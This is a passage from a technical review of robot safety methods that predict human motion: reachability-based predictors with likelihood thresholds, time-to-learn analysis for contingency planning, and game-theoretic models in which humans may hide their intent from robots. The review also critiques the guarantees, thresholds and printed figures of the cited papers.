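The conference paper also states a guarantee. Let $\theta^*$ be whatever actually drives the person's actions, whether or not the robot's list includes it. Suppose that every action with $p(u \mid x;\theta^*) \ge \delta$ also has $p(u \mid z) \ge \delta$ under the robot's belief. Then the prediction contains every position the person can reach through actions that have probability at least $\delta$ under $\theta^*$. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the robot's probabilities are wrong, as long as its belief is good enough to separate likely actions from unlikely ones.

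Bansal and colleagues write that this "can be shown" but give no proof. The dissertation chapter doesn't restate the result, and its only derivation is of the belief dynamics.

The paper states the condition only for the person's position and the robot's belief when the prediction starts. That isn't enough, because the predictor applies the threshold again at every later joint state. Suppose a person in a branching corridor turns left or right at each junction with equal probability. The robot assigns equal probability to two goals, one that makes people turn left 90% of the time and one that makes them turn right 90% of the time. With $\delta = 0.2$, the condition holds because the robot gives each turn a probability of 0.5 at the first junction. After a left turn and a full Bayesian update, the belief in the first goal is 0.9, and the predicted probability of a right turn is 0.9 × 0.1 +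 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the predictor drops that turn. The prediction therefore omits the corridor reached by turning left and then right, although the person's actual probability of making each turn is 0.5.

A change of position can have the same effect. In the two-goal example with an even belief and $\delta = 0.2$, the condition holds at the start for a person walking toward a point midway between the goals. As the person approaches, the directions to the two goals spread further apart, so walking straight ahead becomes less likely under either goal. About 45% of the way there, the density of that direction falls below 0.2. The prediction then misses the person's exact position, though only narrowly at first, because zigzag paths still cover the floor just behind the person.

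If the condition holds at every position and belief along the person's path, the predictor permits every action the person takes, so the set contains their path. A robot cannot check in advance whether the condition holds, because it doesn't know $\theta^*$.

The condition is hard to meet even at the start when the true goal is on the list. Suppose the person is walking to goal two, the robot's belief in goal one is 0.8, and $\delta = 0.1$. Headings up to 81° to the right of goal two are $\delta$-likely for that person, but the predictor keeps only those up to 26°. It drops the rest because it averages over both goals, and a person walking to goal one would be very unlikely to take them.

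If the true goal is on the list, a weaker guarantee always holds. The predictor keeps every action whose density under that goal is at least $\delta / b(\theta^*)$, because the averaged density is at least that density multiplied by the belief in the true goal, $b(\theta^*)$. With belief split evenly among the goals and $\delta = 0.1$, this covers all headings within 61° of the true goal. This condition too must hold at each later state, and the guarantee weakens if the belief in the true goal falls.

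### Unlikely actions and the choice of threshold

The guarantee doesn't cover actions with probability below $\delta$. A person who suddenly turns back for a forgotten bag may leave the predicted set at once. The guarantee also doesn't cover stopping, because the example model assumes the person always walks at a fixed speed. With $\delta = 0.2$ and a belief of 0.8 in goal one, every permitted heading is at first within about 74° of goal one's direction and takes the person closer to it, so the predicted set soon excludes the spot where they are standing. A robot could then plan to cross that spot a moment later. Frequent replanning reduces this danger but doesn't extend the guarantee to a person who stops.

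The framework also provides no rule for choosing $\delta$. Bansal and colleagues warn that a high threshold can make the prediction too optimistic, while a very low one gives the full forward reachable set again. The threshold is also hard to interpret because it applies to a probability density. Its value depends on the units, so 0.2 per radian is the same threshold as 0.0035 per degree, and it is not the probability that the person will leave the predicted set.

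Newer work uses conformal prediction to set the size of the prediction from data. This method measures a predictor's errors on past cases and enlarges its output until it would have covered a chosen share of them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies it to camera images to build sets that contain future body poses with a stated probability, then feeds these sets to a robot's safety shield. *CoCoNav* (2026) adjusts its regions as the robot moves through a crowd and bounds their long-run miss rate. These probabilities are easier to interpret than $\delta$, but a low miss rate still allows a miss in any particular encounter.

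### Sensing errors and several people

The framework assumes that the robot knows exactly where the person is, and motion capture came close to providing this in the experiment. An ordinary robot would have to use its own camera or laser scanner. An engineer can allow for some error in position by starting the prediction from a larger region. Errors in heading are harder to handle, because the robot infers the heading from successive positions. At 0.6 m/s and 200 measurements per second, the person moves 3 mm between measurements, and a sideways error of 3 mm would turn the inferred heading by 45°. Averaging over a longer time reduces the error but delays updates to the robot's belief.

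A robot could handle several people by running one predictor per person and avoiding all the resulting sets, but this ignores how people move around each other. Predicting two people jointly, with two goals each, would need six state variables. The dissertation instead handles groups by extending the 2018 predictor. This method predicts each person separately and relies on falling model confidence to widen the predictions when people interact. Bajcsy and her coauthors demonstrated it with two quadcopters and two people, and simulated five robots among ten pedestrians.

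*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots in earlier demonstrations of that approach had to move slowly because the predictions were slow. Lu and colleagues simulate many random walks in parallel on a graphics processor. This lets them update predictions 125 times per second and handle several people in real experiments. Their method still assigns probabilities to positions and doesn't produce a reachable set.

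### People who react to the robot

The 2020 framework predicts a person's motion without accounting for the robot's. But people step aside, slow down or wave a robot through, so a robot relying on these predictions may wait when the person would have made room for it.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) addressed this for cars. Bajcsy was a joint first author, and the work became chapter 4 of her dissertation. The model treats the human driver as either a leader, who expects the robot to give way, or a follower, who responds to the robot's plan. The robot estimates both the driver's role and its own confidence in the model. As in the 2020 framework, it discards human controls that are very unlikely under the model, but it uses the rest to compute a backward reachable set, which accounts for the robot's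 ability to respond. If the driver doesn't fit either role, confidence drops and the robot goes back to guarding against nearly everything the other car can do. The 2020 predictor has no such fallback, and Bajcsy lists adding one as future work.

In a simulated roundabout, with 20 interactions for each type of driver, the safety controller overrode the planner 4.7% of the time when drivers followed the model, compared with 23.3% for the full worst-case set. Neither method had a collision. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the rates were nearly the same, at 41.7% and 42.1%. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, the robot always relied on the model and collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions.

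## How long the robot needs to learn what a person intends

The 2020 predictor computes pairs of position and belief, then keeps only the positions. Bansal and colleagues also used the pairs to calculate how soon the robot could become confident about what the person is doing. Given a limit on how long its uncertainty can last, a robot can guard against every possibility until then and plan less cautiously afterwards.

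The calculation treats the robot's learning rule as a dynamical system. The robot's belief about what the person intends is part of the state, and each action the person takes raises or lowers it. Reachability then finds the fastest and slowest ways the robot could become confident. The person doesn't have to be trying to inform or confuse the robot, because some possible actions are simply less informative than others.

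The likelihood threshold $\delta$ applies to a different probability here. For prediction, the robot averages each action's probability over its belief. To find the time to learn, it supposes that one hypothesis $\theta^*$ is true and permits the actions that would be plausible for such a person:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{u : p(u \mid x;\theta^*) \ge \delta\}$$

### Straight ahead or at random

In the 2020 example, a person either walks straight ahead, with headings that scatter by 0.1 radians (about 6°), or picks headings at random. The robot starts with a belief of 0.1 in "straight" and 0.9 in "random". With $\delta = 0.3$, Bansal and colleagues computed that if the person is walking straight, the belief in "straight" takes 3.2 seconds at best and 11.2 seconds at worst to reach 0.9. The most informative heading is straight ahead. They give the least informative as 15° and describe it as the least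 likely heading still above the threshold.

The stated Gaussian doesn't fit that angle. Its density is 3.99 per radian straight ahead, 0.3 at about 13°, and 0.13 at 15°. A random walker has a density of 0.16 in every direction. Someone who kept to 15° would therefore look more like a random walker than someone walking straight, and the robot would never reach 0.9.

At 13° the evidence still favours "straight", but weakly. An ordinary Bayesian update multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two densities, which is 25 dead ahead and 1.9 at 13°. Raising the odds from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1 takes a factor of 81, which requires two observations dead ahead or seven at 13°. The printed times have the same ratio, which suggests that the angle is wrong, not the times.

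### The larger of the two worst cases

The robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it needs a worst-case time for each. The overall maximum should be the larger of the two, but the 2020 paper defines it as the smaller, and has the robot guard against both possibilities only until then. Suppose the robot may need up to 2 seconds to recognise a person walking to goal one, and up to 5 seconds for goal two. If it stops guarding against both after 2 seconds, it may not yet have recognised a person walking to goal two. The printed "min" is probably a slip, because the text says the robot will know the true behaviour by that time.

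The choice of threshold matters a great deal in the straight-or-random example. A random walker's density of 0.16 is below the threshold of 0.3, so that hypothesis permits no heading. If the threshold is low enough to permit random walking, a random walker may happen to go straight ahead, and the larger worst-case time is infinite because the robot never learns that the person is walking randomly.

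### The general version

In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) use the larger time and extend the analysis to other learning rules. They work in discrete time, with one step of length $\Delta t$ per observation. The joint state $z$ holds the person's physical state and the robot's current estimate, and a function $f$ updates both after each action.

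An engineer chooses a target set, such as every joint state in which the belief in $\theta^*$ is at least 0.9, wherever the person is. The function $l(z)$ is zero or negative inside this set. (In the avoidance problem, such values marked danger. Here they mark success.) The value function is then

$$V^t(z) = \min\Big\{ l(z),\; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}^t} V^{t+\Delta t}\big(f(z,u)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V^T(z) = l(z)$$

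It measures how close the estimate comes to the target before the final time $T$. The inner minimum describes a person who helps the robot learn as fast as possible, which gives the best case. Replacing it with a maximum gives the worst case. The time to learn is the shortest look-ahead for which the starting state $z^0$ has a value of zero or below:

$$\text{TTL} = \min\{t : V^{T-t}(z^0) \le 0\}$$

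The worst-case time depends heavily on the set of permitted actions $\mathcal{U}^t$. If the set contains every action, the imagined person can abandon their goal just to keep the robot uncertain. The threshold excludes such behaviour, and raising it gives a shorter but less cautious estimate of the time needed.

The equation finds when the belief first reaches the target, but it doesn't require the belief to stay there. A person could behave clearly at first and ambiguously afterwards, so the robot might be unsure again at the worst-case time.

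### Turning left across an oncoming car

In the main experiment, an autonomous car has to turn left at a crossing without signals while an oncoming driver may go straight or turn left. Guarding against both outcomes throughout is safe but slow. Contingency planning, which the paper takes from earlier work by Hardy and Campbell, instead uses one shared stretch of motion that allows for both outcomes, followed by a separate plan for each. The plans separate at the branching time. If this comes too early, the car must commit to a plan while the driver's intention is still uncertain, perhaps from a position where no manoeuvre is safe for both outcomes.

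Bajcsy and colleagues computed the worst-case time for the robot to reach 90% belief in each of the driver's goals, and set the branching time to the larger value. They modelled the oncoming car as moving at 6 m/s with three possible turn rates, and assumed the robot observed it about every 0.09 seconds. They used a probability threshold of 0.27, slightly below the one-in-three chance each turn rate would have if the driver chose at random.

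The simulations varied the starting speeds of both cars, the driver's true goal and the robot's prior. The table gives means and standard deviations. A negative gap means the cars collided.

| Planner | Prior | Distance left to goal (m) | Smallest gap between cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | Not used | 6.88 ± 1.14 | 0.73 ± 0.95 |
| Branches at a heuristic 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 ± 1.89 | 0.19 ± 0.21 |
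| | Wrong | 5.13 ± 1.89 | −1.55 ± 0.99 |
| | Uniform | 6.10 ± 0.79 | −0.76 ± 1.19 |
| Branches at the worst-case time | Correct | 2.33 ± 2.29 | 0.58 ± 0.77 |
| | Wrong | 5.25 ± 2.88 | 0.54 ± 0.88 |
| | Uniform | 3.42 ± 3.13 | 0.55 ± 0.77 |

When the car branched at the worst-case time, the average gap stayed almost the same regardless of the prior, and the car got closer to its goal than when it guarded against both. Branching early was safe on average only when the prior was already correct, and even then the car made less progress.

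These averages don't show that every run was free of collisions. The gaps vary by more than their mean, even for the planner that guards against both outcomes, and the paper gives no collision counts. The heuristic time is also a weak baseline, since Bajcsy and colleagues included it to show the possible effects of an uninformed choice. The planner weighs a collision penalty against progress instead of imposing a hard constraint, so even a correct branching time would not guarantee safety.

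### Places and paths that slow learning down

The best case is also useful because it gives the shortest time in which a robot could notice that its model is wrong. In a simulated bookstore, the robot assumed that a person was walking to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues asked how soon it could become 90% confident that this model didn't explain the person's behaviour. With an even prior, the best-case time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds across 1,010 starting positions. Learning was fast on open floor near the door, where the person could walk away from it. It was slower in a cramped corner, where every move that avoided the shelves was also consistent with going to the door. Robots should therefore be more careful around people in tight spaces.

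The same computation also finds the motions that most inform or mislead an observer. In her dissertation, Bajcsy simulates a person in a living room with two possible goals. When the person took the best direct path, the robot recognised one goal after 1.03 seconds and the other after 2.05 seconds. A deliberately clear path cut the second time to 1.03 seconds but couldn't shorten the first. When the person zigzagged to deceive the robot, the times rose to 5.13 and 3.08 seconds.

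The analysis also works for learning rules other than Bayes'. In another bookstore test, the robot used gradient descent to learn how much a person cared about avoiding obstacles compared with reaching a goal. When it initially assumed that people mostly avoid obstacles, it needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that someone was mostly goal-driven. With a better starting estimate, it could learn any other preference in under 2.2 seconds.

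### When the computed time is wrong

A worst-case time is of little use if the true hypothesis is missing from the model. For example, when the person in the previous section walked midway between two goals, each step fit both goals about equally well, so the robot's belief hardly changed and it was still undecided at its branching time. Adding a hypothesis for behaviour that the model can't otherwise explain, as in the bookstore, helps the robot detect the problem. But if that hypothesis permits any behaviour, it has no finite worst-case time, for the same reason as the random walker.

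The computed time also holds only if the driver keeps to the permitted actions. A driver who takes an action with a probability below the threshold can delay learning beyond that time. Lowering the threshold covers more drivers, but if it admits an action that is equally likely under both hypotheses, the driver could repeat that action indefinitely without the robot learning which hypothesis is correct.

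The grid again limits the number of variables. The driving example needs four: two for position, one for heading and one for belief. Bajcsy and colleagues consider only small problems like this one and hope that approximate solvers will extend the method. The variables don't include the robot's position, so the analysis assumes that the robot's movements don't affect the driver.

### Branching times in later planners

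*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) models the person as reacting to the robot. For each possible intent, the planner computes a path for the robot and one for the person such that neither could do better by changing only their own path. The robot's paths must be the same until the branching time.

The planner re-estimates this time at every step. For each intent, it feeds the person's predicted path to the learning rule as if the robot had observed it, and computes when the belief would become certain enough, which for two intents means about 96% on one of them. It then uses the latest of these times. This takes much less computation than reachability, but it assumes that the person follows the predicted path exactly, so the result is closer to a typical learning time than a worst-case one.

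In simulations with a jaywalking pedestrian and a highway overtaking manoeuvre, fewer than 1% of runs failed. A planner that assumed it would never learn anything was equally safe but less efficient. The simulated people always had one of the modelled intents, so these tests don't show what happens when a person's intent isn't in the model.

Branching too late can also make one of the plans impossible. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) computes the latest time at which a car can still enter either of two driving corridors. If the other driver's intent isn't expected to be clear by then, the car needs a more cautious plan.

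Many of these planners still treat the intent as known once they branch. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025), for instance, assumes complete certainty from that point. In practice, a planner might act once the belief passes, say, 95%. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that how safe this is depends on how well calibrated the inference is.

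A single branching time also works poorly with several people, because the robot may learn one person's intent long before another's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate branching time. In 100 simulated encounters with two people crossing a road one after the other, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. Average planning time per step fell from 1.72 seconds with a single branching time to 0.46 seconds, which is still longer than the 0.2 seconds each simulated step represents. The method also keeps the fixed list of intents.

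### Learning as part of the game

A robot can also do something to find out what a person intends. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, with Bajcsy among the co-authors, put the robot's position, the person's position and the belief into one game. There is no branching time, because the solution accounts for what the robot will learn at every step. Leaving out disturbances and sensor noise, the value function is

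$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ g(z),\; \max\big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_{u_R}\,\min_{u_H \in \hat{\mathcal{U}}(z)} V\big(F(z,u_R,u_H)\big) \big\} \Big\}$$

Here $g$ is negative in a collision, $\ell$ is zero or positive once the robot has reached its goal, and $F$ updates the positions and the belief. A value of zero or more means the robot can reach the goal safely. The set $\hat{\mathcal{U}}(z)$ contains every action available to any type of person whose probability under the belief is above a threshold. This method discards unlikely types of people, rather than unlikely actions as the 2020 predictor does, and restores a type if it becomes more probable.

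The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. Whatever the person does next, the robot must already assign enough probability to a type of person who could do it. In their main example, a car doesn't know whether someone crossing the road is on foot or on a much faster Segway. In one simulation, the person alternated between the two styles of movement to hide which type they were. The car steered left, the person's response showed that they were on foot, and the car then passed safely in front of them.

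The table shows how often each policy failed in 1,000 simulated runs, by colliding or leaving the road. The five-variable version was small enough to solve on a grid. The 18-variable version, which added nine possible goals, required reinforcement learning. Its figures here are for an adversarial opponent.

| Policy | 5 variables, hypothesis holds | 5 variables, hypothesis violated | 18 variables, hypothesis holds | 18 variables, violations possible |
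|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 40.7% | 62.5% |
| Ignores currently unlikely types | 3.1% | 3.7% | 31.2% | 51.3% |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 0% | 22.3% | 8.1% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 36.4% |

In the small version, the new policy was as safe as one that guards against everything, as long as the hypothesis held, and it finished in 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for the other. The large version has no guarantee, because reinforcement learning only approximates the value function. The jump to 36.4% also shows how heavily the policy relies on the robot's inference. The policy failed in 0.5% of runs against people who walked towards a goal with some randomness.

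Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, returned to the 18-variable problem and ran 20,000 simulations of a safety filter based on the same game. The inference hypothesis failed in 475 runs, of which 338 ended unsafely, compared with 100 of the other 19,525. Using conformal prediction, Hu certified that the filter was safe for at least 97.34% of the starting states in its learned safe set.

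Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold, and used the filter only when the prediction was positive. This raised the certified figure to 99.21%. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states. In those cases, the car would have to hand control to a human driver or use a more cautious filter. The certificate replaces the assumption of perfect inference with a measured failure rate, but that rate applies only to encounters like the simulated ones, which all involved the same adversarial opponent. Hu warns that it may not hold if the filter's actions change how people behave.
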